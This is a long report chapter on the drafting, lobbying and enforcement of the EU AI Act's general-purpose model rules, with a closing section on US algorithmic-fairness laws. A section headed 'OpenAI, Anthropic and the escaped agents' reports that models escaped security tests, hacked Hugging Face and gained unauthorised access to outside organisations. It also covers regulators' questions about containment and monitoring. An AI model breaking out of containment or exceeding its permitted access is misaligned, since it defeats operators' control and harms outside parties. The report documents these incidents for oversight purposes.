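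Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), researchers in Cambridge and Valencia, sent a similar warning in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*. They imagined a company that adapts a general language model to make decisions in law or healthcare. It was unclear whether the model's maker or the company would have to meet the requirements, and they feared this would create loopholes. They urged the Commission to deal with the problem "before these systems become more dominant in the market". They also suggested mentioning "alignment" in the article on robustness.

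Both groups wrote about the gap more than a year before ChatGPT was released, but the researchers asked for clear rules on high-risk uses of general-purpose systems rather than duties on every such model.

### The Slovenian exemption

Slovenia held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2021. Its first draft, the Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), drew on written comments from 18 governments and appeared on 29 November. The draft added Article 52a, under which selling or using a general-purpose system would "not, by themselves only" bring it under the Act. Under a new recital, such a system should not count as having an intended purpose. Any company that sold the system for a high-risk purpose, or built it into a high-risk product, would become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

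Under the exemption, the answer to the researchers' question was that the model's maker would not have to help a company that built a CV-screening tool on its model. The presidency did not say which governments wanted the exemption.

The article did help its critics in one way, by giving general-purpose AI a definition and a place in the text that governments could amend instead of having to start a new subject. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, correctly describes the Slovenian text as the first hint that these systems might need their own treatment, but does not mention that the treatment was an exemption.

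### The French reversal

By spring 2022 many governments had commented on the article, several parliamentary committees had suggested amendments, and France, which now held the presidency, was considering a replacement. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) appeared that May and included draft articles that legislators could copy.

The institute argued mostly from the interests of European businesses. It repeated ALLAI's point that the exemption would leave customers to make someone else's system comply. Small companies might find this too expensive or technically impossible, and could lose access to the best models. The institute again cited GPT-3's anti-Muslim bias. It noted that these systems sometimes surprise their developers, as when GPT-3, trained to process ordinary language, learned to write simple computer programs. It did not mention human extinction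 or permanent loss of control.

On 13 May the French presidency deleted Article 52a. Its replacement is in the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022).

| Subject | Future of Life Institute's draft | French presidency's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All general-purpose systems | Those that customers could use as, or in, high-risk systems |
| Main requirements | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the others as far as possible | Risk management, data governance, documentation, instructions, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
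| Checks before sale | With an outside auditor | By the maker itself |
| Way out | None | Excluding high-risk uses in good faith |
| Small and medium-sized companies | Same duties | Exempt |

The most important French change would interpret the "intended purpose" of a general-purpose system as its possible use in a high-risk setting. OpenAI could no longer avoid the requirements by leaving GPT-3's purpose unstated, because a customer might use the model to rank job applicants. Makers would also have to give customers the information they needed to comply.

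The presidency then weakened this by letting a maker escape the duties if its instructions excluded high-risk uses, unless it had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. A maker that learned of significant trends of misuse had to act against them. It is hard to see how the maker of a popular text model could honestly expect nobody to use it for hiring, so a strict regulator might have rejected most exclusions, while a lenient one could have accepted a sentence in the terms of service.

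The two drafts define general-purpose systems in similar words, but both took those words from the Slovenian recital, so the similarity does not show that French officials copied the institute. The officials were already reconsidering the article when the institute wrote, and they rejected its request for outside auditors. The institute may still have strengthened their case. The presidency justified its change by the need to share responsibility fairly along the supply chain, which was also the main argument of ALLAI and the institute.

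### The campaign over the Council's position

Safety and digital-rights organisations worked together to keep general-purpose AI in the law. In *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute warned that the Council's first draft did not deal with the harms of general-purpose AI. In October the institute published an open letter from ten organisations, including EDRi, Access Now and the Dutch group Bits of Freedom. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) quotes their argument that responsibility should depend on each company's control, resources and capabilities. Only a handful of companies, all of them rich, made these systems. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* also stressed that the systems reproduced biases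 against women and people of colour.

American companies wanted the Act's duties to fall on their customers. In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper, which TIME later published. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023) quotes its central claim: "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". Microsoft and Google had already argued that the strictest requirements should apply to companies that deliberately use AI for a high-risk purpose. Their argument had some merit, since a company selling a hiring tool knows far more about recruitment than the model's maker does, though only the maker knows what text the model was trained on.

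Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) used internal documents to trace the lobbying up to that winter. The Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, concluded that the companies had secured exemptions for some of their main products.

The governments agreed on a common position in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. They kept the principle that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to adapt those requirements later through implementing acts, the detailed rules it adopts under a law. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that this provision was already in an earlier compromise by the Czech presidency, so it was not a response to ChatGPT. The delay suited the companies, but it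 also let governments postpone a technical question they had not settled.

### The AI Now brief and the Parliament's rules

Members of the Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022. The subject became urgent with the success of ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In March, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

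Fairness researchers intervened in April, two months before the Parliament's vote, with a policy brief published by the AI Now Institute. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the institute wrote it with Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla, Zeerak Talat and Mehtab Khan. More than 50 organisations and individuals signed it. Gebru had co-written the study of bias in face analysis that the Commission cited in 2020.

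The brief argued that general-purpose models had already caused wide-ranging harm and that nobody could fully correct it in the finished product. The maker chooses the model's data and design. A company that later turns the model into a hiring tool inherits those decisions and usually lacks the access and money to undo them. If the law regulated only the hiring tool, the model's maker would profit from the tool without answering for the part it controlled. The brief therefore called for rules covering a product's whole life, beginning with development.

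They also opposed letting makers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, which was the weakness of the French exception. They thought such a disclaimer would leave sole responsibility with companies that could not reduce all the risks.

They warned against rules that covered only chatbots and language models, and recommended the Council's broad definition. They were more sceptical about testing than the safety organisations were. They feared that a fixed set of tests would become a box-ticking exercise, because researchers still disagreed about how to evaluate these models. They wanted civil society and independent researchers to help choose the methods.

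Fairness advocates asked for binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models for reasons unrelated to superhuman AI. Their case had an advantage over the safety community's because it rested on harm that models were already causing.

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Largely following a Stanford University paper, it defined a foundation model as one that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. Under a new Article 28b, makers would have to address reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Makers of generative models would also have to disclose that AI had produced the output and summarise their use of copyrighted training data. Foundation models would not automatically count as high-risk.

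Makers would now have duties regardless of what their customers did with the model, which met the brief's main demand. But the narrower category of foundation models went against the brief's advice on scope. Sarah Chander of EDRi complained that the new position was much narrower than the Parliament's earlier work.

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, on the Parliament's aims. By his account, it wanted developers to deal with problems such as language bias early, whatever the final application. Zenner was describing his own side's motives, but his explanation closely matches the fairness advocates' argument.

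### Did OpenAI get what it asked for?

In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published in TIME on 20 June, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI had worked to weaken the Act while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. A month earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*, the Parliament's text no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and OpenAI had encouraged the separate category of foundation models. International Business Times reported that Chander, who read OpenAI's white paper for TIME, concluded that the company "got what they asked for".

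Chander had campaigned against OpenAI's position, so her verdict is that of an opponent. The white paper went to the Commission and the Council, but it was the Parliament that made this change, nine months later. OpenAI's seven registered meetings with members of the Parliament in 2023 are a more direct link between the company and the change. But Voss had his own objection to the high-risk label, and other members may have had theirs, for example that a program for drafting birthday speeches did not need the same controls as one for rejecting job applicants.

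The best figures on access come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. Members of the Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 by 12 October, 185 of them with companies and trade associations and about one in ten with civil society. The busiest month was March, when members proposed the high-risk label, with 67 meetings. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Google alone had ten. These figures show that access was unequal, but not which arguments changed anyone's mind.

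### Mistral and the three governments

Negotiations between the Parliament, Council and Commission began after the June vote. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) called for Article 28b to cover all general-purpose systems. They feared that a maker could avoid the extra duties by keeping its model out of other companies' products, and gave Anthropic's Claude as an example of a system that might fall outside the definition. They also wanted outside audits and "know your customer" checks, in which makers would ask customers how they planned to use the model and verify their answers.

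Their reasons had also broadened since 2022. They still cited discrimination, but now also warned that these systems could help small groups develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons, or cause harm through alignment failures. They did not want to leave the details to implementing acts, and said ChatGPT's rapid spread made the rules urgent.

Companies asked governments for weaker rules. In September Google wanted rules only for the most capable foundation models, and only when customers used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles and sub-articles. The US government also suggested that experts checking the models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

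By October negotiators were considering a special tier for "very capable foundation models", whose abilities might go beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". Their makers would face regular outside checks. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated that about ten companies would qualify. On 13 October, before the press reported the plan, Microsoft adjusted its position and told governments that the Act should deal only with the most capable models. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier.

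The strongest resistance came from European governments. France had hopes for Mistral AI, a company founded in May 2023 that raised €105 million within four weeks. One of its advisers, the former French digital minister Cédric O, wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European large language models. He also helped start an open letter against the rules that 150 companies signed. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. After French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October, the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation", according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

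In November the three governments reportedly opposed any rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* confirms that the three did not support the approach taken by Spain, which now held the presidency. France had reversed its position since May 2022, when the rules would have affected mainly American companies. The French draft from that time would probably have exempted a firm as small as Mistral, which had 18 employees in 2023.

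Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, argues that small European firms succeeded where large American ones had failed. He says the European firms had better access to their own governments, gave information that officials trusted, and shared their governments' aim of technological independence. The timing supports this explanation of the November crisis. But Wang overstates the contrast, because the Parliament had already abandoned the high-risk label in June. He also says the final rules left most models to self-regulation, although negotiators agreed on binding basic duties for them.

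### The agreement of December 2023

The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 December, after 36 hours of talks. They dropped "foundation model" as a legal category and regulated general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". All makers of these models would have basic duties, which would be lighter for open-source models. Makers of models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate and test those models and report serious incidents. In a note to the Council of the EU, the Spanish presidency explained that it wanted a new AI Office to enforce the rules centrally because they applied to models rather than uses.

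The Future of Life Institute got the single broad category and the AI Office it had asked for, but not compulsory outside audits or customer checks. It cannot claim sole credit for the broad category, because the AI Now brief had also recommended a broad definition and the Council already had one.

### Who accounts for the result?

Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, write that after ChatGPT's release, European policymakers realised there was a significant gap. The Council's drafts contradict this. The French presidency had proposed duties on makers six months before the release, and the Slovenian presidency had at least noticed the problem in 2021. The release better explains why the subject became so prominent and why the Parliament wrote detailed duties instead of waiting for the Commission. Without it, the final law would probably have looked more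 like the Council's position of December 2022, with some duties for makers and the details left for later.

The presidencies' influence is the best documented because their drafts survive. France's change in May 2022 mattered most, since it made a model's maker responsible for what customers might do with it. Spain then had to find a compromise that the Parliament and most governments would accept.

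The safety community's early role is easier to prove than its influence on the final text. Its warnings of August 2021 are on record, and the Future of Life Institute kept raising the subject in draft amendments and joint letters. But no published document shows officials adopting its wording. Uuk's author biography says that he "contributed to shaping the general-purpose AI and systemic risk provisions". That claim comes from his own side and is plausible but unproven. In the article itself, he gives most of the credit to the EU's institutions.

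The part of the Act that the safety community most likely influenced is the systemic-risk tier, which treats highly capable models as dangerous in themselves. The AI Now brief had not asked for a tier based on capability, but Microsoft also wanted rules only for the most capable models, because that would exempt most others. The tier could therefore have attracted support from people who feared advanced AI and from companies that wanted few models regulated.

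Fairness advocates deserve more credit for these rules than they usually get. Evidence of bias in GPT-3 was the safety institute's most concrete argument in 2021 and 2022, and EDRi and Access Now supported its campaign. The AI Now brief then gave the Parliament a reason, independent of predictions about future systems, to regulate development. The institute's small Brussels team could hardly have succeeded if the rights groups had called its campaign a distraction.

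The companies' influence shows mainly in what negotiators removed or postponed. In November 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory judged that the companies had largely prevented the rules that foundation models needed, but it was a campaign group assessing its opponents' power before the talks had ended. A few weeks later negotiators imposed duties on the model makers themselves, an outcome that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had spent more than a year trying to avoid.

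## What do the general-purpose rules require, and are they enforced?

Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had duties under Chapter V of the AI Act, with heavier duties for the most capable models. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. By early December it had questioned more than 30 companies but had not opened formal proceedings or fined anyone. The high-risk rules, which cover the hiring and policing tools that fairness advocates had publicised, were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them by sixteen months.

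### Duties of every provider

Article 53 of the Act puts four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a provider must document its model for the authorities, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the documentation must cover, among other things, the tasks the model should perform, its architecture, its number of parameters and its evaluation results.

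Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) and architecture. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that they must still have a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
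|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
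| Adequate cybersecurity for the model | No | No | Yes |

Fairness advocates had wanted makers to answer for what they put into their models, and these duties only partly meet that demand. A company that builds a CV-screening tool on someone else's model can now expect a description of the model's abilities and limits. The documentation must also describe any methods the maker used to detect bias. But Article 53 does not require the maker of an ordinary model to look for bias or correct it.

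### The tier for systemic risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the model.

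Officials cannot easily measure "high-impact capabilities", so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). OpenAI reported in its GPT-3 paper that training the model took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. GPT-3 showed anti-Muslim bias, but its compute alone would not have put it in the upper tier.

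Compute is a convenient measure because a company knows the figure before it releases the model. However, it measures the effort that went into training, not how dangerous the model is, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations. The Act allows for this. A provider above the threshold must notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its parameters, the size of its dataset and its number of registered users.

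The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Christoph (2026) estimated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission imposes these fines itself, so companies cannot benefit from being based in a country with a slow regulator, as critics say they have under the GDPR.

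### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which thirteen independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides the details. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two help every provider comply with Article 53, while the third concerns only providers of models with systemic risk.

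The Safety and Security chapter names four risks that a company must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, for example when a model helps someone make a weapon
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving people on a large scale.

Before releasing a model, a company must have a written framework for managing these risks and apply it to that model. It gathers evidence, for instance by testing whether the model can carry out a cyberattack, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk that it set in advance. If the model fails, the company must add safeguards and assess it again, or not release it. The company must normally also use independent evaluators, unless the model is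 similar to one already shown to be safe or it cannot find anyone qualified. It must also protect the model's weights from theft and report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under a separate commitment, a company must assign four internal roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people in those roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. After release, the company has deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

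The maker of a frontier model writes its own criteria, and no official has to approve the model before it goes on sale. The seller of a CV-screening tool has much the same freedom, since it also checks its own compliance. The difference is that the AI Office receives the frontier company's report and can challenge it.

According to Christoph, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is the most prominent company to have refused. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties, but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Commission has indicated that they can expect more requests for information.

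The Code has limited legal force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that only harmonised European standards create a presumption that a company complies. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any standards for general-purpose models. Until summer 2026 it could have formally approved the Code and made it valid throughout the EU, but the Digital Omnibus removed this power. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

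### Discrimination in the drafts

Discrimination is not among the four named risks. The experts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks in their first two drafts, in November and December 2024, but in the third, in March 2025, they moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider.

The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, argued that the experts had made assessing fundamental-rights risks optional. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process that month because it thought the Code did too little to protect reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to complain that the draft narrowed what legislators had agreed.

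The experts partly gave way. Under the final Code, a company must consider risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, when it lists possible systemic risks. But the company decides whether any of these risks is systemic for its model. If it decides that none is, it can skip the full assessment that it must run for cyber offence and loss of control.

The Act's definition of systemic risk allowed the experts to leave discrimination off the named list but did not force them to. A risk must be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and much weaker models, such as GPT-3, can also be biased. But the definition also names fundamental rights and refers to the models' reach, and a biased model with hundreds of millions of users could affect far more people than any single hiring tool. The Commission's notice of August 2026 is closer to the campaigners' reading, because it lists "threats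 to fundamental rights" alongside the four named risks.

### Powers and first requests

The Commission spent the first year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of answers for businesses, it calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and promises to continue them after August 2026. If they fail, it can demand information, test the model, order the company to reduce a risk, and fine it. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model or take it off the market.

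A regulation that took effect on 10 August, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out the detailed procedure. When the Commission tests a model, it can ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal how officials are testing the model. In an emergency, it can stop a company from offering a model even before opening formal proceedings. Companies have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years to impose a fine.

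The AI Office used the mildest of these powers first. On 24 August it sent out its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, did not find the requests simple. He thought they showed that officials expected companies to have worked out whether their models counted as general-purpose or systemic, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or complied in another way. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55.

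AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* reported that the Commission had written to more than 30 unnamed companies around the world, and that most of the questions concerned safety and copyright. Two of the Code's three chapters cover those subjects. The Commission's spokesman did not emphasise discrimination, if the questions covered it at all.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the escaped agents

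Two incidents in the summer had made safety hard for officials to ignore. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic said the same month that its models had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems. The incidents were far from catastrophic, but both involved AI acting outside its operators' control, which the Commission had called speculative in 2017.

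Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Officials judged them insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said the first requests to makers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked, too, about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

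Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the two incidents, because both happened during tests and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. If the exemption applies, a company could have no duty under the Act to contain a model when its developers know least about what it can do. But Article 55 requires companies to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, which would mean little if events during development never counted. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might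 use this argument to treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. It may matter whether the models involved, or closely related ones, were already on sale. The EU's courts have not ruled on any of this.

### Staff and advisers

Before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen told a member of the Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, adds that most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds. Forty people is many more than the five or so posts that effective altruists filled in EU AI policy in early 2022, but few for supervising the world's largest technology companies. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

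Pour Demain and two other organisations wrote to EU leaders in the autumn to ask for full enforcement. According to Uuk's newsletter, they pointed out that the strictest duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on how much compute a company has used. Researchers in Cambridge had made a similar argument about compute records in 2020.

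The AI Office also has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. According to the Commission, the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Both were already representing the panel at meetings in November. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, was the founding executive director of CSER. Moës has led The Future Society, which also signed the letter to EU leaders.

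Among the panel's other members, Charlotte Stix helped to coordinate the Commission's expert group when it argued about AGI, and José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote the Cambridge response to the 2020 consultation. Three more, Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, helped to draft the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The panel includes legal scholars and ethicists as well as people who study catastrophic risk, and the Commission also chose members for expertise in subjects such as cybersecurity.

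The panel can issue an alert about a systemic risk by a simple majority, which allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate a model or order changes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how far people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves, a danger that the expert group had played down in 2019.

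Digital-rights groups have a stronger position in a second advisory body, the Advisory Forum, which includes industry, civil society and academia. In November its members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of two co-chairs. The other co-chair works for a Portuguese AI company.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 to simplify the Act. According to the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council agreed on 29 June. The Parliament's research service dates the adoption to 29 May, but the official text is more authoritative. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied.

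| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

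Legislators said they delayed the rules because the standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. They said this had raised companies' costs above what was expected. The record supports their claim about the standards, as CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

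These reasons did not apply in the same way to general-purpose models, because companies already had the Code to follow and the Commission did not need 27 governments to set up authorities. The high-risk rules were vulnerable because the Commission had modelled them on product safety law, which leaves the details to standards bodies.

Critics who want lighter rules were not satisfied either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the duties will return largely intact.

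Fairness advocates did gain something from the Omnibus. It bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The Omnibus also widens an exception that had allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The exception now covers other systems and models too, where strictly necessary. Legislators made clear that this creates no duty to look for bias.

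The delay mostly harms people affected by high-risk systems. Certain users of these systems, including public bodies, will have to assess their effects on fundamental rights before using them. EDRi asked for mandatory assessments in 2020, and the Commission is now testing a template, but the duty does not begin until December 2027.

The delay also postpones Article 25, the part of the high-risk rules that links them to the general-purpose rules. It requires a company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk product to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the buyer needs to comply. The seller of a CV-screening tool, for example, cannot rely on it yet. The article also lets the provider of a general AI system refuse to help a customer who turns it into a high-risk one, if the provider has clearly ruled out that change. The AI Now brief opposed this kind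 of disclaimer in 2023, but the Omnibus kept it.

Systems already on the market get even more time. If a company starts selling a CV-screening tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until the company significantly changes its design. Systems meant for public authorities, such as software that scores people claiming benefits, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

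## Did early fairness laws in the United States give their advocates a lasting advantage?

American lawmakers took up algorithmic discrimination several years before any of them passed a law on catastrophic risk, so the United States is a second test of whether acting early gives advocates a lasting advantage. By December 2026 the early start had gained fairness advocates little. Congress had not passed their main bill, the White House had dropped a statement of principles, few New York City employers had published audits under the city's hiring law, and Colorado had repealed the most ambitious state law before it took effect. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, without an earlier safety statute to build on.

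### A bill and a blueprint

Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019, a month before Buolamwini presented her results to the House oversight committee. The bill would have had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, require large companies to check their automated decision systems for bias, inaccuracy and privacy problems. Members of Congress have since introduced new versions, but none has passed.

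The White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It contained five principles, including protection from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative. It had no legal force, so companies could ignore it. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and ordered officials to remove barriers to AI, advocates could not ask a court to enforce the blueprint.

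### Hiring audits in New York

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it has applied since July 2023. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to classify or recommend job candidates, so it is the closest American counterpart to the EU's rules for CV-screening tools. Unlike the EU, which put most duties on the tool's seller, New York put them on the employer. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates in the city.

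The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants. The women's impact ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer may keep using the tool once it has published that figure. A rejected woman could still sue under ordinary discrimination law. City officials added detailed rules in 2023, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

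The best evidence on how employers responded comes from *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports. They had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents, searching as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

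The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. One with no published audit may use no such software, may have decided that its software isn't covered, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance". Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit, because a low ratio could help someone suing them for discrimination.

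Other counts also suggest that few employers took part. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites research that found only nineteen audits in the law's first six months. By early November 2024 researchers could find 116. Consumer Reports concluded in *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals*, a summary of the employer study, that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the published audits.

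Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. This makes the innocent explanations for the students' results less convincing, though the sample is small and the Comptroller identified only possible breaches.

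DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reported that the department had promised improvements. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which had more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, from the FTC. The firm was describing the department's work in general. Still, an early law can help its advocates later, because Levine can send inspectors to employers without waiting for the council to pass anything. But inspectors alone will not solve the problem of scope as long as employers decide for themselves whether the law applies.

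### Colorado's repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's SB 24-205 in May 2024, though he said he had reservations. It was the first broad state law on AI discrimination, and its vocabulary of "high-risk" systems, developers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) resembled that of the EU Act. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Two years later, before any of these duties took effect, he signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

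| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
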